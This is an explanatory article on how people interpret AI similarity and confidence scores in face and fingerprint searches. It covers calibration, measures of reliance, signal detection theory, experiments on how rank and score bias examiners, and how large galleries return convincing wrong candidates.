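# How people use AI similarity and confidence scores when choosing among options

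## What model scores mean and how reliance on them is measured

Many AI systems show people a score for each option, which may indicate how closely a face resembles a photograph, how probable a diagnosis is, or how well an applicant fits a job. In a police face search, for example, the screen shows a still from a shop camera on the left and three photographs from a database of custody images on the right. The photographs are, in order, candidate A with a score of 0.62, candidate B with 0.58 and candidate C with 0.41. The investigator has to pick one of them, or none.

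The still is the *probe*, the image of unknown origin. The database is the *gallery*, and the row of three is the *candidate list*, the highest-scoring items the search returned. A *selection task* is any task in which a person picks one option, several or none from candidates that a model has scored, ranked or recommended.

The screen shows each candidate's rank (A comes first) and *similarity score*, the model's measure of how alike two items are. Other software might add a verdict ("match") or a recommendation ("review A first"). The investigator can't tell from any of these how likely it is that A is the person in the still. A score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance, because of how the score is calculated.

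### From two photographs to a verdict

A face recognition system finds the face in each image and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Engineers train the system on many photographs of many people, so that two images of one person end up with similar lists. The system then compares the lists. As Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, explain, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

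cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine, which is calculated without using probabilities, is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each face is represented by two numbers, the vectors for two faces might be (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 0, so the similarity is also 0.

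A *threshold* is the score above which the system declares a match. In the system that Mueller and colleagues used, raw scores ran from −0.1 to 1 and the threshold was 0.3. The researchers expected their participants to find a threshold of 0.5 easier to understand, so they rescaled the scores, mapping 0.3–1 onto 0.5–1 and everything lower onto 0–0.5. A displayed score of 0.50 therefore corresponded to a raw cosine of 0.30, and neither number meant a 50% chance of a match.

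Choosing a threshold is a policy decision. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, set thresholds by false match rate, the share of different-person pairs that a system wrongly accepts. Because the four commercial algorithms they used score on different scales, they found separate thresholds for each one, at false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. A stricter threshold accepts fewer different-person pairs but also rejects more same-person pairs. Searching a gallery requires a stricter threshold than comparing two photographs, because a large gallery contains more lookalikes.

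Commercial scales differ. Amazon's Rekognition returns a similarity between 0 and 100, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that the customer's threshold or workflow, not the software, determines whether two faces count as a match. The face-matching vendor Innovatrics computes its score as −10 × log₁₀ of the false accept rate (another name for the false match rate), so 30 corresponds to about one false accept in 1,000 and 50 to about one in 100,000. A 50 from Innovatrics is therefore strong evidence of a match, while a 50 from Rekognition is the middle of a scale with no fixed meaning, and a 0.50 in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues is a borderline case. Users who switch products but interpret scores the way they did before will misread them.

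### Similarity, confidence and rank

A *confidence score* is a model's stated probability of being right about an option. Unlike a similarity score, it can be checked against how often the model turns out to be right. A model has good *calibration* if its confidence scores match the share of cases it gets right. For example, it would be right in about 80 of every 100 cases in which it gave 80%, with a similarly close match at 60%, 90% and other scores.

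Converting a similarity score into a calibrated probability requires knowing how common true matches are among the pairs the system compares, which the two photographs can't show. Suppose a score of 0.62 occurs ten times as often among true matches as among mismatches. If half of all pairs are true matches, the odds that a pair with this score is a match are 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one pair in a hundred is a true match, the same score gives odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

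Good calibration is also not enough to make a confidence score useful. On two-answer questions where each answer is right half the time, a model that gives 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users choose. Useful scores must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Poor calibration is still a problem, because users can become overconfident when a model's scores are too high.

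Product documentation can blur the distinction between similarity and confidence. The AWS reference page for *CompareFaces*, the Rekognition function that compares faces, uses the phrase "similarity confidence score". The function also returns a separate number called "confidence". According to the documentation that Quantargo reproduces, this number expresses how sure the system is that a box in the picture contains a face, so an investigator would be wrong to read a 99 there as near-certainty about identity. The AWS page also recommends human review before any decision that affects a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

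A candidate's rank holds less information than its similarity or confidence score. Scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.41 produce the same order as scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, but only the second list has a clear favourite. Every search has a top candidate, even when the person in the still is missing from the gallery. NIST (2019), the US standards agency that tests face recognition algorithms, reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Some systems leave out the numbers and show a *prediction set*, a shortlist designed to contain the right answer in a chosen percentage of cases.

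### The ideal use of a score

Suppose a search leaves two candidates, A and B, and one of them is certainly the right person. The investigator studies the faces and is 70% sure it is A. A well-calibrated model then gives B an 80% probability. What should the investigator now believe?

Odds make this easy. The investigator's own view puts the odds on A at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The model's view puts them at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25 to 1. If A and B were equally likely before anyone looked, and if the two views rest on independent evidence, the odds multiply:

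(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58

Odds of 0.58 to 1 are a probability of about 37%. The investigator should switch to B, with 63% confidence, which is a good deal less than the model's 80%. (If A and B were not equally likely at the start, both views already include the starting odds, and the investigator has to divide the product by them once.)

Real people do not weigh the two views this neatly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the calculation in logarithms, so that multiplication becomes addition, and gave each part a weight:

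log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the model's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The ideal user has b = d = 1 and judges the strength of the model's evidence given what they already know. A user with b smaller than d gives the model too little weight relative to their own view. In the example above, an investigator with b = 0.5 and d = 1 ends up at 54% for A and wrongly continues to favour it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated these weights from 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without the model's probabilities for each condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists shifted their assessments toward the model's, but too little. They also treated its output as independent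 of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

That second mistake does more damage. Multiplying odds assumes that, for any given true answer, the model is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong. This assumption fails when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose the investigator and the model each give B 80%. If their evidence is independent, the odds on B are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both views come from the same jawline in the same blurred still, the second view adds nothing and the right figure is still 80%. If that still is misleading, both will be misled, and multiplying their odds will make the investigator more certain of the wrong face.

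In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, a person who only gives the model too little weight still gains from seeing it, but one who ignores the overlap between the model's information and their own can do worse than without it. This fits their finding that assistance helped when the model was highly confident and hurt when it was uncertain.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in theory how overlap between a person's information and a model's affects whether the model helps. It defines overlap as the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With little overlap, even a person who counts the shared information twice gains from the model. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one makes up for the double counting. With heavy overlap, the assisted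 person is never the best option, and either the person alone or the model alone does better. These results assume that the person never learns to correct for the overlap, which is a strong assumption for anyone who uses one system daily and finds out how cases ended.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. These cases are harder to count than to define because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the model may have reached it without the model's help.

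Most experiments therefore ask twice. The participant answers, sees the model's output, and answers again. In Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, 20 used this sequence. The first answer, the model's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Four of them say something clear about reliance:

| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer | What happened |
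|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

In the other four cases, the person's initial answer and the model's answer are either both right or both wrong. The older way of counting looks only at the model's answer and the final answer. If both of those and the person's initial answer are wrong, it counts the case as over-reliance, even though the participant may not have looked at the model's answer.

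Two ratios avoid this problem by using only the rows in the table. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give them as follows, with the names here matched to the table:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct reliance on the model / (correct reliance on the model + under-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

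RAIR is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct when the model is right. RSR is the share of their right answers that they keep when the model is wrong. An ideal user scores 1 on both.

Many studies report cruder measures that ignore whether the model was right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the model's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. For example, two people might disagree with a model on the same 20 two-answer questions, of which the model got 10 right. If each person switches on 10 questions, both have a switch fraction of 50%. But if one switches only where the model was right and the other only where it was wrong, the first has a RAIR and an RSR of 1, while the second scores 0 on both.

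When answers lie on a continuous scale, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. It is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. The investigator who was 70% sure of A, saw the model give A 20% and ended at 37% has a weight of advice of 33/50, or 0.66, which is the ideal weight in that case. If the investigator had begun at 70% for B and the model had given B 80%, the ideal final answer would be 90%, higher than either estimate, and the weight of advice would be about 2. Researchers who treat 1 as full reliance will misinterpret the answer of a person who combines two agreeing opinions correctly.

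*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports typical values from an experiment with 52 participants. They diagnosed a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with a recommended diagnosis from a model that was right on 28 of 40 images. Median RAIR was 0.61 in the low-stakes group and 0.67 in the higher-stakes group, and median RSR was 0.42 and 0.33 respectively. The RSR values mean that when people had the right answer and the model recommended the wrong one, they usually switched to the model's answer.

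### Sensitivity and criterion

A change in accuracy can mean that people got better at telling right from wrong, or only that they began to lean another way when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two. For pairs of faces, the hit rate H is the share of true matches that a person calls matches, and the false alarm rate F is the share of mismatches that the person calls matches. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

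c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well a person tells true matches from false ones, regardless of any leaning toward one answer. It is 0 for someone who guesses. The *criterion*, c, measures that leaning, and is positive for a person who tends to answer "no match" and negative for one who tends to answer "match". Some researchers count a correctly spotted mismatch as the hit, which flips the sign of c, so comparing c between papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

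Edakoth and colleagues asked 801 untrained reviewers to judge face pairs without any information from an algorithm. Commercial algorithms had wrongly scored all the mismatched pairs above a threshold. Reviewers recognised 67% of the true matches. They wrongly judged 8.5% of the mismatches that passed only the loosest threshold to be matches, which gives a d′ of 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81 and a c of 0.46. They made this error more often on the mismatches with the highest scores, where the false alarm rate was 21%, d′ fell to 1.24 and c fell to 0.18.

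A display might make reviewers more willing to say "match", raising hits from 67% to 80% and false alarms from 8.5% to 16.6% while sensitivity stays at 1.81. Accuracy would then rise from 79% to 82% if half the pairs are true matches, but fall from 89% to 83% if only one pair in ten is. An experimenter who reported only accuracy could conclude that the same display helps or harms, depending on the share of true matches in the test.

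The formulas don't work for rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. Mueller and colleagues, like many others, replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of pairs. They had 16 mismatches, so a participant with no false alarms is assigned a false-alarm rate of about 3%. With so few mismatches, one false alarm changes an individual's d′ considerably.

### When person and model together beat the model

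*Complementarity* means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Beating the model is harder than beating the unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a person with a more accurate model can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is involved.

Take a two-answer task and a model that is right 93% of the time. A person reviews every answer, keeps 95% of the right ones and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, so the team's accuracy is:

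0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.40 = 0.8835 + 0.0280 = 0.9115

If a model is right 93% of the time, a reviewer who overturns 5% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones lowers accuracy to 91.2%. Right answers are much more common than wrong ones, so the reviewer loses 4.65 percentage points by overturning right answers and regains only 2.8 by correcting wrong ones.

To break even, the gain has to cover the loss. Write a for the model's accuracy, k for the share of right answers that the person keeps and r for the share of wrong answers that the person rejects. The team beats the model when (1 − a) × r is larger than a × (1 − k), or:

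r > (1 − k) × a / (1 − a)

Here that is 0.05 × 0.93/0.07 = 0.664. The person must reject about 66% of the model's wrong answers just to draw level. The bar climbs steeply as models improve:

| Model's accuracy | Share of wrong answers to reject, if the person keeps 95% of right ones | The same, if the person keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 93% | 66% | 13% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
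| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

The condition is even stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because r then counts only the wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one.

Judging by the table, the reviewer's main fault seems to be overruling the model too readily, and signal detection theory supports this. The reviewer accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.39. Under the standard assumption of two normal curves of equal width, a reviewer with that sensitivity would do best to overturn about 0.5% of right answers and only 12% of wrong ones. The team would then reach 93.4%, a gain of less than half a point instead of a loss of nearly two. A larger gain would require a reviewer who is better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

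Whether a reviewer can do that depends on how often the reviewer and the model are wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define *error correlation* as the correlation, across cases, between whether the person is wrong and whether the model is wrong. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, is wrong 25% of the time. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the reviewer's own judgement is right on 75% of the cases that the model gets wrong, which is above the 66% in the example. At an error correlation of 0.2, that figure falls to 43%. Unaided judgement is only a rough guide to what people catch once they have seen the model's answer, but it is hard to see how seeing the answer would help them make up the shortfall.

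The most encouraging measurements come from image labelling. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers label noisy pictures of animals and objects. The underlying scores of a person and a classifier correlated at about 0.4, against about 0.7 for two people, and a mixed pair often beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This comparison doesn't establish that a mixed pair beats the model alone. Because a statistical formula combined the answers, it also leaves open whether a person at a screen could make use of the information they contain. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, proved that a decision maker can guarantee a gain when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, meaning the model tends to be right where the person is wrong. The evidence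 on faces is less favourable. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people's accuracy on a pair of faces tracked the algorithm's similarity score, so people and software were likely to fail on the same pairs.

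## Fingerprint and face lists with altered order and scores

Fingerprint examiners see much the same display as the investigator with the shop-camera still. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) takes a crime-scene mark as its probe, searches a gallery that can hold tens of millions of prints, and returns a candidate list, often of 10 or 20 prints in order of score. An examiner then compares the mark with each print and reaches one of three conclusions: identification, exclusion or inconclusive.

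That conclusion should depend on the ridges in the two images, not on a print's place on the list or the score beside it. One way to test whether the place and score matter is to change them while keeping the prints the same. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, did this in three experiments with 23 working examiners, all qualified to give fingerprint evidence in court. The examiners made the comparisons as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in a study, which matters because people who know a case is invented have less reason to believe what the list implies about it.

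### Moving the true match

For Experiment 1, the researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality, since earlier work had found stronger bias with poor images. They searched each mark against a small gallery of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints and made five versions of its candidate list. One version left out the matching print. The others placed it at the top, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), low down (eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20) or at the very bottom. Different examiners got different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared at different positions.

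Every examiner had to reach a conclusion on every print, even after finding a match. That came to 2,400 comparisons each and 55,200 in all, of which 1,832 were of true matches. The examiners missed 502 true matches, or 27.4%, by calling them exclusions or inconclusive. Position made little difference:

| Position of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
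| Low | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The top and bottom figures are almost the same, which would be surprising if examiners simply lost interest as they went down a list.

Position did change how long they looked. Examiners spent longest on the true match when it was at the top, longer even than at the bottom, where the recorded times also included the extra button presses needed to submit the list. They also spent less time per print on lists of 20 than on lists of 10. Quick comparisons ended in a miss more often than slow ones, so the researchers fitted a model in which the effect of position could vary with the time spent:

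- True match at the top: log odds of a miss = 0.62 − 0.31 × log(time)
- True match anywhere lower: log odds of a miss = 1.97 − 0.59 × log(time)

If the times are in seconds and the logarithms are natural ones, the model predicts these rates:

| Time spent on the true match | Missed at the top | Missed lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 48% | 65% |
| 30 seconds | 39% | 49% |
| 100 seconds | 31% | 32% |
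| 300 seconds | 24% | 20% |

A true match listed below the top is at a large disadvantage if the examiner looks at it for ten seconds, but at no disadvantage if the examiner looks for a couple of minutes. This interaction between position and time was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

The table is weaker evidence that haste causes errors than it appears to be. The examiners chose how long to spend on each print, and one who moved on after ten seconds may have done so because the mark was poor or because the answer already seemed obvious. Either could lead to errors even if haste played no part. Position also affected viewing time, so quick comparisons at the top probably involved a different mix of prints from quick comparisons lower down. The researchers merged the three lower positions into one group only after seeing that viewing times at the top position stood out. They warn that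 their data show only a correlation between time and error. Experiments that impose a deadline, which a later section covers, are better suited to finding a cause.

In a later review of bias in forensic science, Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) summarised the same 55,200 comparisons as showing more missed matches near the bottom of the list. The overall miss rates, 26.3% at the bottom and 26.2% at the top, don't support that.

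### False identifications at the top

Examiners made far fewer false identifications, the more dangerous kind of error. They made 49 in 53,368 comparisons of prints that did not match, or about one in 1,100. These errors clustered in the first and second places on the list. With each step down the list, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% in lists of 10 and 42% in lists of 20.

Similarity alone could explain this, because the software puts the most similar prints at the top, and those are the most likely to fool an examiner wherever they appear. Dror and Wertheim tried to rule this out by looking only at lists that also contained the true match. They argued that if similarity alone caused the errors, examiners would not pick a wrong print when a better one was further down the list. In the lists of 20 that contained a true match, examiners made four false identifications,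 all of prints in first or second place and all with the true match below.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Examiners missed more than a quarter of true matches, and an examiner who misses the right print can still mistake the most similar wrong one for a match. The researchers inserted the true match at different positions, but the wrong candidates apparently kept the software's order, so the most similar ones stayed near the top.

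In 37 of the 49 cases of false identification, the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, despite knowing that a list could contain at most one. The researchers' discussions with examiners suggested that the likely cause was a double click or pressing the wrong button. The 12 remaining false identifications were still concentrated near the top of the lists, clearly in lists of 10 (p = 0.007) and less clearly in lists of 20 (p = 0.09).

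Removing the likely slips has a larger effect on the lists that contained the true match. No false identifications remain in the lists of 20, so all four errors described above came from lists on which the examiner had marked at least two prints. A few remain in the lists of 10, all in high positions, but they are too few to be statistically significant. Dror and Wertheim point out that examiners may slip because they expect the answer at the top and are less attentive as a result, so removing all 37 slips might remove part of the effect. That is reasonable, but the most alarming claim, that a high rank can draw an examiner to the wrong print while the right one is on the same list, still rests on a handful of errors.

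The rate of false identifications is also a poor guide to the rate in casework, where galleries are far larger and hold more lookalikes. The examiners' working rules may have reduced the effect of position too. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they have made an identification, so an examiner there who wrongly identified the first print would never reach the true match below it.

### Changing the scores

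Experiment 2 used new marks and new lists. It again had 55,200 comparisons, but only 1,224 involved true matches. Dror and Wertheim describe it as a test of scores alone. In some lists, they widened the range by raising the highest scores and lowering the lowest. But their results also compare lists in the original order with lists in which they had paired each score with a random image.

Examiners missed 304 of 1,224 true matches (24.8%). (One table also lists 204 incorrect decisions on these comparisons, which must be a mistake, because only 304 fits the total once the 918 correct and 2 pending decisions are counted.) Stretching the scores had no detectable effect on misses (p = 0.19). Reordering the lists raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (p = 0.004). If the two kinds of list were equally common, the miss rate rose from roughly 21% to 28%. As in Experiment 1, the harm was mostly in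 quick comparisons.

Because the reordering paired the scores with random images, it changed both the position of the true match and the score beside it. True matches had an average score of 2,936 in the original order and 1,539 in the reordered lists, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rank and score. When the researchers analysed score instead of order, examiners missed true matches with higher scores less often (p = 0.008), again mainly when they worked quickly. Some of the link between scores and misses may not come from the display, because in lists that keep the software's order, a high-scoring match is often a clearer one.

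The 31 false identifications in Experiment 2 again clustered at the top of the list and were associated with short viewing times. In lists of 10, reordering more than tripled the odds of a false identification (p = 0.025). This partly answers the doubt about Experiment 1, because the top print in a reordered list is no longer the best lookalike. In lists of 20, however, reordering had no detectable effect (p = 0.24). Resolving the doubt would require testing whether the clustering held within the reordered lists, and the researchers had too few errors to do so.

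In Experiment 3, the researchers varied the position of the true match, the order of the list and the spread of the scores together, using another new set of prints. Examiners missed 285 of 1,832 true matches (15.6%) and made 22 false identifications. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on misses by itself (p = 0.57 for order, 0.47 for spread and 0.88 for position).

Examiners looked longer at true matches with higher scores, but the position of the match had no detectable effect on viewing time (p = 0.30). In Experiment 1, position had changed viewing time.

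Dror and Wertheim then searched for the combination of factors that best predicted misses, dropping those that did not improve the fit. In the resulting model, higher scores were associated with fewer misses when the scores had been stretched apart. Under some conditions, misses also became more common with longer viewing, the opposite of Experiments 1 and 2, and the researchers call the direction of the main effects surprising. Trying many combinations and keeping those that fit will pick up some noise, so this result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

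In their abstract, Dror and Wertheim write that examiners were "unaffected by the scores of the matching prints", but their tables show more mixed results. Although stretching the range of scores did not change the overall miss rate in either experiment, the individual score beside a print was associated with viewing time in Experiment 3 and with misses in Experiment 2. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that scores did not have "such strong effects" as ranking. Even that comparison is difficult, because the experiment that most clearly showed harm from reordering changed both the order and the scores.

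### Three faces with random scores

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) ran a simpler test with faces in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 149 members of the US public online to play forensic examiners, and showed them a surveillance image of a robbery suspect and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. All three men looked somewhat like the suspect but were presumably innocent, so the right person was never on the list.

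Each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" out of 100. The researchers told participants that a higher score meant the algorithm rated the face as more similar to the probe, so this was a similarity score despite its label. The researchers put the three faces in a random order for each participant and always gave 98 to the first, 90 to the second and 84 to the third, so the scores were unrelated to the faces.

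Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then picked the candidate they thought was the same person, or none of them. Of the 149, 37 picked nobody, 2 did not answer and 110 picked someone:

| Score and position | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98, first | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90, second | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84, third | 3.20 | 33.6% |

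Ratings were a full point higher for the faces with the highest scores than for those with the lowest, although the scores were assigned at random. The picks showed no such pattern, with counts of 38, 35 and 37 people.

Because the highest score was always in first place, the difference in ratings could come from the score, the position or both. People may rate the first face they see higher whatever its score. The lack of an effect on picks is easier to interpret, since the candidate with the best score and the best position got barely more than a third of them. But with only 110 picks, the true share could be between about 26% and 43%, so the study could have missed a moderate bias towards the top candidate.

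People may say that a face looks more like the suspect without choosing it more often because 98, 90 and 84 all look like high scores. A participant who reads 84 as "84% sure" has little reason to rule that man out, even while agreeing that the man with 98 looks more like the suspect. The ratings may also partly reflect the program's scores, which participants had just been given. Someone who knows that software found a strong resemblance may report a stronger resemblance without feeling any surer about who the man is.

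Participants were also inattentive. At the end, they saw six statements about the candidates and had to select the true ones. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error, but that would have left only 21 of the 149 participants, so they kept everyone. Enough people must have noticed the scores or the order to change the ratings, but results from such an inattentive group are weak evidence that scores have no effect on choices.

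The same participants did a second task with another suspect and three new candidates. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a piece of biography instead of a score. The candidate with convictions for similar crimes got 51% of the picks. The one who had served in the coast guard got 23%, and the one who was already in prison when the crime took place, and so could not have done it, got 26%. Here the information changed choices, but its overall effect on the similarity ratings was marginal. A story may influence people's choices more than a number does. But the faces were all Black in the biography task and all White in the score task, and most participants were White. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that people may lean more on outside information when they judge faces of another race, which they find harder to tell apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

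Together, the fingerprint and face experiments make it hard to say whether rank or score has the stronger influence. Fingerprint examiners spent more time on the top-ranked candidate in one experiment and on high-scoring candidates in another. Lay people adjusted their ratings to a display in which rank and score always agreed. The two usually agree in real systems too, so the practical question for a police force is whether to show them at all.

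### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Kassin and colleagues proposed in 2013 that candidate lists should be reasonably short and in random order, so that examiners could not develop a habit of judging candidates by their position on the list. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka add that the most cautious system would also hide the scores. They also offer a milder version, in which the examiner records a decision before seeing the score and may then change it, but has to document the change.

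Official guidance has mostly addressed how examiners reason rather than what the software shows them. SWGFAST, the US working group that wrote guidelines for fingerprint examiners, declared in its *Position Statement on the Role of AFIS Ranks and Scores* (2011) that ranks and scores have no role in forming or stating a conclusion. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator warned in 2020 that examiners come to expect hits at or near the top of the list, which can influence their decisions. Telling examiners to ignore a number is easy, but it won't do much if the number affects how long they look at a print without their noticing.

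The main objection to shuffling is that the order is informative. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports validation tests at the FBI Laboratory in which the gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best sign that the first was correct. When the gap was 1,200 or more, the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials. The laboratory's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search as a result.

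A made-up example shows what an examiner loses when the list is shuffled. Suppose that half of all lists of 10 contain the true match, and that when they do, it is ranked first 95% of the time. Before any comparison, the first candidate has a 47.5% chance of being the match and the fifth has about a 0.3% chance. Now suppose that the examiner finds a resemblance that is 100 times as likely between two prints from the same finger as between prints from different fingers. This raises the first candidate's chance to 99%, but the fifth's to only 22%. In a shuffled list, each candidate starts at 5%, and the same resemblance raises that to 84% regardless of position. An examiner who knows the rank is therefore right to want more evidence for the fifth candidate than for the first.

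The software and the examiner compare many of the same ridge details, so this calculation counts some of the evidence twice, as with the jawline in the blurred still. It is safer for a court if the examiner's opinion rests on the prints alone and any use of the score is visible as separate evidence. Examiners can achieve this by recording their decision before they see the score.

Shuffling can also slow examiners down, and how much depends on whether they may stop once they find the match. If a list of 20 contains the true match and there is a 95% chance that it comes first, an examiner who may stop there looks at about 1.5 prints on average, compared with 10.5 if the list is shuffled. When examiners must compare every print, as in the experiments by Dror and Wertheim, shuffling adds no comparisons, but it may add minutes because examiners no longer have a reason to pass quickly over the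 prints lower on the list.

A laboratory could keep much of the saving by using the scores to set how many candidates the examiner sees, then shuffling those candidates. This fits Kassin and colleagues' preference for short lists. The length of the list could still give the examiner some information about the scores, since an examiner who gets only one candidate can guess why the others were left out.

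Shuffling also leaves lookalikes on the list. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a mark from a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings and identified it as that of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Two weeks after the FBI arrested Mayfield, the Spanish police told the bureau that the mark belonged to another man, and the FBI withdrew its identification. According to the US Justice Department's inspector general, whose review the Forensic Science Regulator quotes, the examiners found as many as ten points of unusual similarity and then, influenced by Mayfield's prints, began to see further features in the mark that were not there.

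The Dutch national police have rules against that kind of backward reasoning. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes their system, which Riemen manages. An examiner making a full comparison first marks the features of the crime-scene mark, using colours to show how sure they are of each, and locks this analysis before seeing the candidate's print. They mark any feature they notice only afterwards in blue. When an examiner finds a hit on the list, two others independently compare the mark with that single print. They don't see the list, so rank can't affect them. If the examiner finds no hit, other examiners can repeat the search and review a new list, up to three rounds in all, which gives them another chance to find a true match that was missed low on an earlier list.

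Even this force had adopted only part of the proposal. Its candidate lists left out names and case details but still showed the score. Gibb and Riemen write that the police are considering removing the score and shuffling the list, but that this needs more research first.

Later evidence on fingerprint accuracy is fairly reassuring about false identifications, but it doesn't concern ranked lists. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports on 156 examiners who judged pairs of prints from FBI database searches. They wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs, and one participant made most of these errors. No two examiners made the same false identification, which is a good argument for an independent second opinion. They wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs and called another 17.5% inconclusive. Because the examiners judged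 assigned pairs, the results can't show whether rank would have helped or misled them.

Dror and Wertheim were cautious about shuffling. They wrote that two things need to be known: whether ranking influences examiners, and whether it helps them enough to outweigh the bias. Their experiments address only the first. In Experiment 1 they spread the true matches evenly over four positions, while in casework most are at the top, so an examiner who trusted the ranking was bound to do worse in the experiment than at work. Experiment 2 did not test shuffling either, because the reordered lists still looked ranked and the examiners did not know that the top candidate was there by chance. To test shuffling, researchers would have to tell examiners that a list is in random order, hide the scores, keep true matches as common as in real searches, and compare the hits, false identifications and hours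 of work with those from ordinary ranked lists.

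## Face searches that return convincing wrong candidates

Shuffling a candidate list or hiding its scores doesn't change which faces are on it. Face recognition software returns faces that resemble the probe image, so the wrong candidates tend to be people whom a human reviewer also finds hard to reject. Larger galleries make the problem worse because searching more people turns up more and closer lookalikes.

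### How many candidates are wrong

Take a gallery of one million photographs and a threshold with a false match rate of one in 100,000. The average number of wrong candidates above the threshold is:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the person in the probe is in the gallery half the time, and the search finds them in 99% of those cases, the average search also returns 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 right candidates. The share of candidates above the threshold who are the right person is therefore:

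0.495 / (0.495 + 10) = 4.7%

A system that wrongly accepts only one pair in 100,000 thus produces lists on which about 19 in 20 faces are wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the share depends heavily on the size of the gallery:

| Photographs in the gallery | Wrong candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5% |
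| 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

The table makes large galleries look a little worse than they are, because a larger gallery is more likely to include the person. The calculation also treats a search as a series of separate comparisons between two photographs. NIST does a similar calculation in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) and warns that it strictly applies only to algorithms that search this way, and not all of them do.

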